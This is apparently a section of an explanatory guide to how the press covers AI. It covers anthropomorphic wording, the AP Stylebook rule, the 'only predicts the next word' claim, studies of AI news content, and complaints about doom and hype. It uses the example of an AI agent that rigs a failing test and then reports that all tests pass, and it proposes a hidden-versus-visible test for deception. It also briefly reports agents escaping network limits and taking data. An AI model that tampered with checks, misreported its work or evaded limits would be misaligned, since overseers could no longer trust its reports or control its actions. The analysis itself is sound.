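- **What the key word means.** "Failure", "use" and "prompt" each had more than one possible meaning in these cases.
- **The denominator,** chosen to suit the reader's question. A town's share and a nation's share can point in opposite directions.
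- **The range,** especially when it includes zero or rests on a handful of cases.
- **The date of the measurement** and the version of the AI system, which can matter more than the date of publication.
- **How anyone knows.** A measurement, a calculation from averages, a permitted maximum and a survey answer deserve different amounts of trust.

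## The words used for what AI systems do

Verbs such as "decided", "lied" and "wanted" both describe an event and explain it, so a single verb can imply a whole story. Readers can't tell from the verb how much evidence supports it, as they could from a sample size printed beside a percentage. **Anthropomorphic language** describes a machine as having human thoughts, feelings or intentions. Its critics think it makes AI systems seem more capable than they are and obscures the role of the people who built them. Its defenders answer that mechanical wording can make the same systems seem more harmless than they are.

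### One log, four descriptions

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix some software so that all its automated tests pass. One test keeps failing. According to the log, the agent edits that test so that it always passes, then sends the programmer the message "All tests pass." A reporter could describe this in at least four ways.

| Description | What it asserts | What it implies | What it helps a reader predict |
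|---|---|---|---|
| "The model decided to deceive its user" | The model chose to create a false belief | It knew the truth and had a motive, and the blame is its own | It will hide other failures, especially where nobody checks |
| "The model misled its user" | The message gave the programmer a false belief | Perhaps that this was deliberate | Its reports need checking |
| "The model disabled a failing test, then reported that all tests passed" | Two actions, in that order | The actions were connected | It may tamper with tests on similar tasks |
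| "The program produced text" | Some output appeared | Nothing unusual happened | Almost nothing |

The last description avoids anthropomorphism, but it would apply equally well to a system writing a recipe, and it leaves out the change to the programmer's files. The third description is closest to the log and is the most useful to someone who has to work with the agent.

The first description might be correct, but this log isn't enough to establish it, because the agent might have lost track of its own edit before it wrote the message. A tester could check by repeating the task 100 times with every edit visible to the programmer and 100 times with the edits hidden. If the agent disabled the test in 2 of the visible runs and 40 of the hidden ones, its behaviour would depend on whether the programmer could find out, and "deceive" would predict that behaviour better than "made an error". If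 the numbers were about equal, the case for "deceive" would be much weaker. Neither result would show whether the model experiences anything when it "decides", though many readers will assume that it does.

### The Associated Press rule

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, publishes a Stylebook that guides the wording of many newsrooms. Its first chapter on AI appeared in August 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The agency's announcement, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* (Meir), advised journalists to avoid gendered pronouns for AI systems and language that attributes human characteristics to them. It also warned against quoting company representatives about the power of their technology without checking their claims.

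On 23 September 2026, AP restated the rule more bluntly on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." Columbia Journalism Review quotes AP's advice to instead "explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it" and whom it could affect.

Landymore (2026) collected objections in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, an article for the technology site Futurism. Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, noted that an AP film review had described the fictional robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. He argued that people routinely use mental words without meaning them literally, and that a style guide should distinguish this from literal use. Dean Ball of OpenAI asserted that AI systems clearly do think and understand.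 He considered a definition of thinking flawed if it excludes systems that can independently solve Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics.

Ball thinks AP gave the wrong answer, whereas Rozenshtein objects that a style guide gave an answer at all. All three critics work for companies that benefit when their products seem capable, so there is reason to be wary of Ball's certainty, but Rozenshtein's objection would be just as good coming from someone with no such interest. AP would expect its reporters to attribute a disputed claim, and here it stated one as fact. It could have given the same practical advice by writing that experts disagree about whether AI systems think or understand, so reporters should describe what the systems do.

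AP's sentence also treats four different verbs alike, though a reader could agree with AP about "feel" and disagree about the others. "Feel" concerns experience, for which there is no accepted test. In the everyday sense of "understand", people check whether someone understands by asking new questions, as a teacher does with a pupil. "Want" can mean to desire something consciously, or only to keep working towards a result after a first attempt fails.

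Landymore's headline continues "Because the Associated Press Stylebook Clarifies That AIs Don't Have Feelings". None of the three critics had said that AIs have feelings. Rozenshtein objected to AP's confidence, and the other two discussed thinking and understanding. The headline left out the debatable parts of AP's sentence and kept the part that sounds silliest to deny, and the word "clarifies" implied that AP was right.

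AP does not seem to have replied to these critics publicly. In August, a Bluesky user asked it to ban "hallucinate", the usual word for when a chatbot makes things up, as an "inaccurate, industry-friendly term". According to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026), AP did not look ready to change its position but seemed open to revisiting it.

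The AP Stylebook's rules are also hard to follow together. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that the May 2026 edition added an entry for "AI agent", describing systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. A reporter covering such a system usually has to explain what it was trying to do, which is close to saying what it wanted.

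Neutral wording for what AI systems do is hard to find. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* (roughly "Can one say that AI 'thinks' and 'understands'?"), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, reads AP's rule as advice to be careful, not as a judgment about whether machines have minds. The report suggests replacing "the system understands the task" with a more neutral statement that the system correctly interprets the request and gives a result. But interpreting a request is surely as mental as understanding a task. "The system gave the right answer" avoids this problem, and an editor could check it.

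### Hidden people and inflated abilities

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie of the IT University of Copenhagen argue in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026) that anthropomorphic language hides the people responsible for a system. "ChatGPT helps the students" makes the product the actor, when students chose to use it and a company chose to sell it. They also argue that verbs like "told" and "ignored" oversell a machine by leading readers to believe it can mean what it says or pay attention, as a person can. Companies encourage this by giving their products a chat window and having them write "I".

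The complaint dates back to at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott, whom Bender and Inie quote, warned against what he called wishful mnemonics. He wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was meant to demonstrate. He proposed calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. The same test works for news stories. If a reporter replaces "reasoned" with a meaningless label and the remaining facts no longer suggest reasoning, then the story had no evidence of reasoning besides the verb.

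Exaggerating AI's abilities can alarm people as well as sell products. Davis argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an opinion piece for the trade magazine Editor and Publisher, that attributing human motives and emotions to machines can make them seem more threatening than they are.

Bender and Inie's point about responsibility is well founded. The July headlines about OpenAI's "rogue" models, for example, left out the company's own decisions. But mechanical wording can also hide the people responsible. "A software fault exposed customer records" gives the software no human characteristics, yet it names nobody responsible. Only naming the company and its decisions solves that problem, whichever verb is used.

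*How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) suggests replacement wordings that vary in quality. "Automatic transcription" is clearer than "speech recognition" and makes the software sound less human. "The students used ChatGPT" improves on "ChatGPT assisted students" because it attributes the decision to the students and doesn't assume that the product helped.

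Bender and Inie suggest replacing "hallucination" with "undesirable output" because, they argue, a model generates true and false text in the same way, and only readers can tell them apart. But "undesirable output" also covers rude jokes and refusals to answer reasonable questions, so it leaves out the main fact, that the statement was false. A reporter writes for those readers and could just say that the chatbot's answer cited a court case that doesn't exist.

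They also want to replace "goal" with "success condition". That would blur the distinction between what a developer wants and what a system pursues. In OpenAI's test, for example, the developer wanted solved hacking problems but the agents went after the answers, and readers need a word for what the agents were pursuing.

For "AI agent" they propose "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because the initials make an unpleasant acronym. They admit that some of their phrases are clunky, think a little friction may be useful, and invite better ideas. The agent phrase is long, but its bigger fault is that it suggests unreliability before the reporter has given any evidence, much as "intelligent" suggests competence.

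One of their recommendations, naming the particular system, would help almost any story. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project and argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The term now covers programs that calculate the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech and write essays. Someone who reads in one story that "AI" has found a new drug and in another that "AI" has invented a quotation may think the same system did both.

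Not every human-sounding verb misleads. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University studied how common humanising language about AI is, and were surprised to find that writers did not typically use it. They told News From The States that even "learns" did not always liken the technology to a person in context. People have long said that a phone "thinks" it is in another time zone without meaning it literally.

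### What mechanical wording can hide

On 29 August 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a plain-English account of the Hugging Face incident. He called coordinated groups of agents "civilizations" and described agents as feeling time pass and becoming giddy with excitement. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) describes the argument that followed. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called the account "dangerously misleading" but agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. Sriram Krishnan, another critic, praised Patel's timeline and told everyone to read it. Both critics largely accepted Patel's account of the events but objected to the words he used.

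Like Bender and Inie, Matthew Kenney argued for avoiding human terms because they shift blame from the company to an abstract entity. Shevlin answered that there is also a danger of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism". He wrote that people who think of these systems only as tools will imagine them as "far more inert, passive, and dumb than they really are". An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon conceded that human terms bring in some bad abstractions, but thought that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people for the future better than avoiding such terms at all costs.

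Their argument is about prediction, so it can be checked against cases. A reader told that a tool had malfunctioned would expect it to stop or do something random, like a jammed printer. A reader who imagined a determined person would have come much closer to predicting what OpenAI's agents did.

Describing AI systems as if they were people can mislead in other ways. In the UK institute's July test, Mythos 5 concluded on thin evidence that a project's maintainer was an AI, which few human programmers would have done. Some observers of the Hugging Face incident said agents had sacrificed themselves or committed suicide for the group. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, objected to using such loaded terms for an agent's shutdown. The terms suggest that the agent valued its own survival and gave it up, but an agent's stopping is not evidence of either. A reporter could say that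 some agents took steps that ended their own runs and helped other agents continue, if the logs supported both parts.

Hurley finds that a person's employer doesn't predict which side they take. Kasirzadeh and Shevlin both work at Google DeepMind. Sam Altman calls the technology a tool, and Roon works for his company. Readers who knew the dispute only from the phrase "AI bros" would probably have expected the industry to take one side and everyone else the other.

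Most stories don't require a reporter to choose a side. A reporter can write, "OpenAI ran a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and its agents got past the limits on their internet connection and took data from another company." This identifies who was responsible and what was alarming about the behaviour, and leaves open what, if anything, the agents experienced.

### "It only predicts the next word"

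The best-known way to play down a chatbot is to say that it only predicts the next word. Even the Columbia Journalism Review column that supports AP's rule refers to "autocomplete machines". Predicting the next word is part of how developers train a language model, and readers need to know about the rest of the training to judge the description.

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, the model processes enormous amounts of text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train the base model on examples of instructions and suitable responses, which is called instruction tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the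 model produces answers, people or programs score them, and the procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". He said they produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word is likely to follow another. Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument that this is false of systems like ChatGPT and that such claims are an example of what Joseph Heath calls highbrow misinformation.

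Piper demonstrated the difference with GPT-2, a small base model that OpenAI released in 2019. When she gave it the words "who was the president in 1880", it continued the sentence with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the request as more text to continue. Claude, which has had the later training, wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes. The poem was poor, but it followed the instruction and named the right president.

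The demonstration shows well what a base model does, but it exaggerates how much the later training contributes, because Claude is also far larger and newer than GPT-2. Piper acknowledges that her example is a very weak text predictor. A large base model can often answer a factual question if the user writes the prompt as a quiz with the earlier questions already answered.

She also points out that a chatbot can write surprising, improbable text on request, which seems odd for a machine that only picks the most likely word. This refutes the idea that chatbots always write the most ordinary sentence, but not the more careful claim that they write likely continuations of the prompt, since improbable text is a likely continuation of a request for it.

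The strongest reply came from a commenter under her article, who wrote that "All LLMs [large language models] in all stages of production are next token predictors." The commenter argued that later training shifts the probabilities, but that almost all the information in the model comes from the first stage. ChatGPT and Claude do still write one token at a time. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

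That fact puts very little limit on what a model can write. By the rules of probability, the chance of producing any passage of *n* tokens is a product:

P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token *n* | all earlier tokens)

The description "predicts the next token" fits anything that writes from beginning to end, whether it is a table of word frequencies or a mathematician typing out a proof. It doesn't specify how the probabilities arise, and a good next token may depend on a great deal. For example, a writer has to have followed the plot to choose the last word of a detective story that ends "the murderer was". The description is accurate but incomplete, and saying that a system "only" predicts the next token adds a conclusion that doesn't follow from it.

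"Predicts" is also a doubtful word for a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning. When a base model gives a token a probability of 30 per cent, it makes a forecast that anyone can compare with real text. When the chatbot does so, the number is just how often it would write that token there, and there is no existing text to check it against. "Produces text one token at a time" is true of both models, and using that phrase would settle this part of the dispute.

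| Claim | Kind of claim | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude write one token at a time | Technical | True |
| Their training consists only of predicting existing text | Technical | False |
| They cannot do a particular task | Empirical | Test the current model on that task |
| They do not understand anything | Partly a matter of definition | Testable if "understand" means handling new cases correctly |
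| They have no inner experience | Philosophical and scientific | No accepted test |

Harper moves from the first row to the fourth, and by writing "will not" he also makes a forecast about systems that nobody had built. According to Piper, he has also promoted the essay as an answer to the claim that AI will transform employment in the short term. An employer deciding whether to replace a bookkeeper with AI will want to know whether the accounts will be correct, and can't learn that from the fact that the system produces tokens or from the meaning of "understand".

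Piper supports her view of AI's abilities with tasks Claude did for her. It installed GPT-2 on her laptop within five minutes, and it fixed a crashing video game after reading a screenshot of the error message. These real tasks are evidence against the view that such systems can only mimic, but they are one user's successes. The commenter had asked Claude to add a feature to a program and, because of subtle bugs, saved no time and may have lost some. Piper goes too far in the other direction when she writes that almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour comes from the later training. She and the commenter may be talking about different things, since a model can acquire most of its knowledge in the first stage of training and most of its usefulness in the later ones.

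### Experiments on wording

The dispute over verbs matters to news coverage only if wording changes what readers believe. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. People who saw the companion video believed more strongly than the other groups that the models had mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. Because the groups were random, the video probably caused the difference. But the study tested a whole video about companionship, and one verb in a headline may have much less effect.

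Bender and Inie's essay asserts that anthropomorphic language promotes misplaced trust, but their own earlier experiment complicates that claim. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga, Bender and colleagues showed 954 people eight pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two legal advisers. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, was described in human terms and the other in plain terms. The researchers asked which product people would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both.

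When asked about their own use, people chose the product described in human terms in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51.0 per cent. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points if the choices are treated as independent, so the wording probably had little or no overall effect on trust. The result is more credible because at least one of the researchers had good reason to hope for a different one.

The average may hide differences between products. For personal assistants and recommendation systems, participants chose the human description about 55 per cent of the time in both rounds of the experiment, even though the researchers changed the kind of human wording between rounds. For drones, 57 per cent preferred the plain description in the first round, but choices were about even in the second. With so many comparisons, a few such differences could appear by chance.

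The study also required people to pick one product from each pair. Some said they distrusted both and chose the one that could do less damage, such as a system that recommends hobbies over one that deals with money. The products may have mattered more to them than the verbs.

The two experiments measured different things, so their results are compatible. A person can believe that a chatbot has intentions without trusting it more, and might trust it less. Beliefs about intention matter more for a story about an agent that misbehaved. Neither experiment used news stories or changed only one verb. Researchers could do both by giving four groups the same article about the disabled test, using a different one of the four descriptions for each group, and asking readers what the agent had done and what it would do next time.

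## What AI coverage contains overall and how readers respond to it

Most of the AI stories discussed so far drew attention because somebody objected to them, so they can't show how common such faults are. Measuring that requires a sample chosen without regard to quality. Several teams have collected thousands of AI stories this way, using language models to do most of the reading.

### The moral of the story

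Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared English-language coverage in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They searched 12 news outlets for articles from January 2022 to September 2024 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search returned 48,201 articles, some of which matched only because they mentioned Air India. A language model then listed each article's three main topics, and the researchers kept the 8,924 articles that had AI among them. For comparison, they added 1,000 rejected articles from each region. In their abstract, they describe all 12,924 articles as being about AI, but nearly a third are comparison articles that did not have AI as a main topic.

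Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then wrote a one-sentence moral for each story and reduced it to at most three keywords. For example, the moral of a story about a lawyer who filed citations invented by a chatbot might be that people should check what a machine tells them, and its keywords might be "caution" and "responsibility". Piper and Pearman classed 13 keywords as cautionary, including "risk", "safety" and "accountability", and ten as about innovation, including "progress" and "growth".

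North American stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral. They used "skepticism", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias" more often, and "prosperity", "community" and "cooperation" less often.

The cautionary list is broad enough to include "trust" and "security", so a story praising a bank's AI for protecting customers could count as cautionary. Two people checked the keywords that the models proposed for each of 100 articles and rated 96 per cent of GPT-4o's and 82 per cent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. But this is an easier test for the models than matching keywords that people had chosen themselves.

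The North American stories come from four newspapers, with 39 per cent from the Wall Street Journal. The outlets they are compared with include China Daily, which the Chinese state runs, and Al Jazeera English, which the government of Qatar funds. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how freely reporters can criticise a technology that their government promotes. We can't tell from the study whether North American coverage is unusually cautious or coverage from some of the other outlets is unusually positive.

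### Is the gloom about AI?

Piper and Pearman also had the models rate each story as negative, neutral or positive. The table gives the estimated share of negative stories.

| Region | Stories about AI | Comparison stories |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8% to 14.7% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

The North American papers were more negative than the others in both AI stories and comparison stories, but their AI stories were less negative than their comparison stories. When the researchers adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals fell from 15.1 points to 5.0. They conclude that the generally negative tone of the region's news explains most, but not all, of its caution about AI.

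This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The comparison stories all came from a search for AI, so they aren't a sample of ordinary news. The paper prints the tone questions that the models answered, and they are about how the story portrays AI. If Piper and Pearman used the same questions for the comparison stories, the ratings may reflect a passing mention of AI rather than the tone of the article.

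Adjusting for tone is also a problem because it probably removes some of the caution that the researchers were trying to explain. If a newspaper reports that a hospital's AI missed tumours, a language model will probably rate the story as negative and its moral as cautionary, both because of the missed tumours. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of data can't establish causation. A better test would rate the same newspapers' coverage of crime, sport and business.

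Tone also varied by subject. In North America, AI stories about politics, law, and media and entertainment were the most negative, while those about healthcare, finance, retail and computer chips were generally more positive. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, research press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024. The tone was generally positive and became more so over time. When people discussed risks at all, they often mentioned only that the information might be wrong, and they rarely explained that a language model generates its answers instead of looking them up.

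Someone who follows AI mainly through health news could therefore get a much more positive picture of it than someone who follows it through political news. An average across all subjects may not describe what either of them reads.

### Which risks get covered

A newspaper's country and political leaning also affect which dangers of AI its readers hear about. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o found at least one negative effect of AI in 12,385 of them (40 per cent) and sorted the effects into seven categories of risk.

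Among those articles, social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 per cent of those from South Africa but only 25.1 per cent of those from Israel. Deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, appeared in 38.6 per cent in Australia and 31.1 per cent in the United States. Unhealthy reliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions appeared least often, in 9.3 per cent overall.

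For American outlets, the researchers added political ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The table shows how often the outlets furthest to the left and right covered four of the risks.

| Risk | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

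Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. For example, they reported that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT might favour the left because its training included Wikipedia. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on the arrest of a pregnant woman, Porcha Woodruff, after facial recognition software wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. Two people could both conclude from the news that AI is biased and still hold nearly opposite beliefs about whom it harms.

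Only 5.8 per cent of the American articles (about 460) came from outlets in the right-wing category, so the percentages for that category are less precise than the rest. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had identified, because the others had disappeared or required a subscription or registration. Their sample therefore represents free news better than it represents the newspapers in Piper and Pearman's study.

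*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study by the same team, examined news coverage in 27 countries up to October 2024. Of six categories of risk, societal risks received the most coverage. Existential risks, such as human extinction, received the second least, ahead of only environmental risks.

### Why tone is not accuracy

These measurements don't show whether the coverage was accurate. A gloomy story about Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project can be fair, and a cheerful one about Medvi's sales misled people. If AI were about to cause great harm, a press that printed only warnings would give a more accurate picture than one that balanced them with good news. Piper and Pearman suggest only that journalists ask whether a story's moral follows from its evidence or from habit.

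To measure accuracy, researchers would have to compare each story with the documents behind it, as Sumner and colleagues did for health news, and ask readers what they had concluded. None of the content analyses above did either, and the earlier research that Allaham and colleagues review mostly describes the themes and sentiment of AI coverage. These studies therefore don't show how often AI stories mislead. Measuring that would be harder than in health news, because a health story usually rests on one published paper, while an AI story may rest on an interview, a demonstration or a forecast.

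### The complaint about doom

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months, and warned that AI could destroy humanity. The story led the evening news on ABC and NBC. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) called the warning unsubstantiated and accused the press of repeating it without explaining how little evidence supported it.

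Karl Bode, who writes about technology and media, thinks that criminals could use AI agents to develop biological weapons or attack a power grid, and that the fear of automated hacking is largely genuine. But he objects that coverage of extinction displaced more ordinary subjects, such as corruption, weak regulators and software that denies people health care.

He is right that one resignation is poor evidence about the fate of humanity. AI companies employ so many people that somebody will probably resign with a warning whether the danger is large or small. Coxon's arguments, and any inside knowledge he had, deserved more coverage than his resignation.

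Bode's own account is selective, though. In his first article, he says Coxon believed that software could soon gain human-level awareness. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) wrote that the press had falsely told the public that software "had gained human-level awareness". That turns a warning about the future into a claim about the present, which is much easier to refute. The case for worrying about extinction also doesn't depend on awareness, because a very capable system pursuing the wrong goal could be dangerous whether or not it experienced anything.

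He also describes a second Anthropic employee, who put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, only as a 29-year-old researcher making off-the-cuff calculations. This seems to be Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. Mentioning his role would have made him harder to dismiss, and mentioning his view of current models would have made his estimate less alarming.

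### Who benefits from the warnings?

Bode thinks the technology industry persuaded the press to spread these fears. He argues that stories about doom make the software look powerful, make it easier to pass laws that protect the largest companies, and distance executives from their own decisions. *They’re Covering the Wrong AI Story* (Downes, 2026) summarises an essay with a related complaint by Jeff Jarvis, who writes about journalism. Jarvis wanted reporters to examine the philosophies of AI company leaders instead of treating those leaders as experts. Downes found the essay overstated, crude and too long, but added that "it's not wrong".

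The complaint also came from the conservative site NewsBusters. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) accused the media of promoting regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. But he praised CBS, one of the three big networks, for letting viewers decide for themselves in that evening's coverage. His praise counts against treating "the press" as a single actor.

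In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt traces the warnings to the Rationalist and effective altruist movements and to wealthy donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. She says people in these movements want to stop AI companies' work, whereas Bode and Jarvis see the warnings as a way for companies to gain power.

The two accounts are partly compatible. In 2000, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded an institute concerned with dangerous AI, so today's companies did not invent the idea, though they may still benefit from it. Weiss-Blatt also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the Rationalist forum LessWrong, as writing that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If so, some executives may believe what they say. A person who gains from a warning can still be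 right, so reporters need to check the argument as well as name the donors.

The dispute extends to the word "doomer". After the November 2026 US midterm elections, a Politico headline used it for the winning opponents of AI companies. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, Jarvis (2026) objected that the doomers are the technologists who claim their own product could destroy humanity and therefore want control over it. But many people who expect disaster don't build AI and don't want anyone to have that control. Politico's subheading avoided the problem by naming the groups in the coalition as "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates".

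Weiss-Blatt suggests a simpler reason for alarming coverage, which is that people read it. She reports that a Guardian journalist said an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. She also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13 per cent concerned positive uses of AI. The other 87 per cent could include neutral headlines and stories about lawsuits as well as predictions of doom.

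### The complaint about salesmanship

Other critics think the press mainly promotes products. In *Sincerity Wins The War*, the prominent AI sceptic Ed Zitron attacks coverage of a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. He says outlets including Fortune, Business Insider and Mashable repeated a "completely made up figure as if it was fact", and praises the journalist Allison Morrow for challenging it.

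This complaint overlaps with the one about doom. A graduate will probably find the forecast frightening, but an employer who wants to cut the wage bill may read it as an advertisement. A content analysis that sorted coverage into positive and negative would have to put the story in one group, though critics could cite it as evidence of both faults. Either way, a reporter should ask how Amodei arrived at one half and tell readers if no calculation supports it.

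Sceptics' forecasts need checking too. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, by the blogger danluu, looks at a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that none of the big technology companies really knew how to grow any more. Meta's revenue rose 22 per cent year on year in 2025 and 30 per cent in the first half of 2026. Revenue at Google's parent company rose 15 and 23 per cent over the same periods. Revenue isn't the only sign of a company's health, but these figures contradict the claim about growth.

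Zitron's poor forecast doesn't make Amodei's number more reliable. A reporter who quotes one of them to balance the other is presenting two opinions without evidence about jobs.

### The complaint that coverage understates progress

A third group of critics thinks the public has heard too little about how fast AI is improving. The best evidence on this is about forecasters rather than newspapers. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened.

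| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
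| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, made the largest errors, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

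Not every forecast was too cautious. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked AI 2027, a scenario of exceptionally fast progress they had helped write. They found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later revised that to about 75 per cent. Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. All five measures in the table track achievements by AI systems or companies in areas of rapid progress, so they are a poor guide to how much AI had changed ordinary workplaces.

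Newspapers could have erred in either direction. If a reporter in early 2025 had surveyed AI researchers and accurately reported the median answer on mathematics, readers would have expected to wait nearly 30 years for something that took less than two. A reporter could also have presented a disagreement fairly without helping readers judge who was right. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

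To measure how accurate the press itself has been, someone would have to draw a random sample of old articles, extract every statement about what AI would or wouldn't do by a certain date, and check them all. Todd did not do this, and neither did the critics Bode, Zitron and Weiss-Blatt. The three critics chose their examples from so much coverage that they could have found plenty of doom, salesmanship and complacency whatever the typical article was like.

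All three complaints can also be true at once. A newspaper could exaggerate what a product does today, underestimate what its successors will do in a year, and report a prediction of extinction without explaining the reasons for it.

### Misleading headlines above accurate articles

Experiments can show whether these editorial choices change what readers believe, and some of the most useful ones are not about AI. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, gave people complete articles and changed only the headline. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2 per cent in the past year but fallen by 10 per cent over a decade. Some readers saw a true headline about the long decline, and others saw a true headline about the recent rise.

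Readers of factual articles better remembered details that matched the headline than details that didn't, but they still drew reasonable conclusions. With opinion pieces, the headline changed readers' conclusions. One article presented a scientist's view that genetically modified food is safe alongside a campaigner's warning against it. People who read it under a headline about health risks expected more harm from such food than the evidence in the article supported.

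Ecker's participants had the whole article in front of them, and the headline still influenced them. This counts against the frequent defence that a story gave the test conditions further down. The experiment used short articles in a laboratory, so we can't tell from it how large the effect would be for somebody skimming a report about blackmail at a fictional company. Many people also read only the headline, so accurate text below it can't help them.

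### True stories that reached millions

The harm a misleading story does depends on how many people read it and how much it influences each of them. If a false story led 2 per cent of its one million readers to give up a plan to get vaccinated, it would change 20,000 decisions. A true but misleading story that swayed only 0.5 per cent of 50 million readers would change 250,000.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) made this calculation with real data in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*. They ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how vaccine headlines changed intentions to get a COVID vaccine. They then used machine learning and ratings from the public to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021, and combined the predictions with the number of people who saw each link.

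Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view, but few people saw them. Allen and colleagues estimated that unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines had 46 times as much effect in total. The most widely seen of these unflagged stories was a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. More than 50 million people saw it, over a fifth of Facebook's American users. The headline was accurate and said that the authorities were investigating, but it did not indicate how many vaccinated people had not died.

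The total is an estimate, since the experiments didn't cover all 13,206 links. Participants also reported only their intentions, and some may have acted differently. But with a ratio of 46, the estimate could be far off and outright falsehoods would still be the smaller problem.

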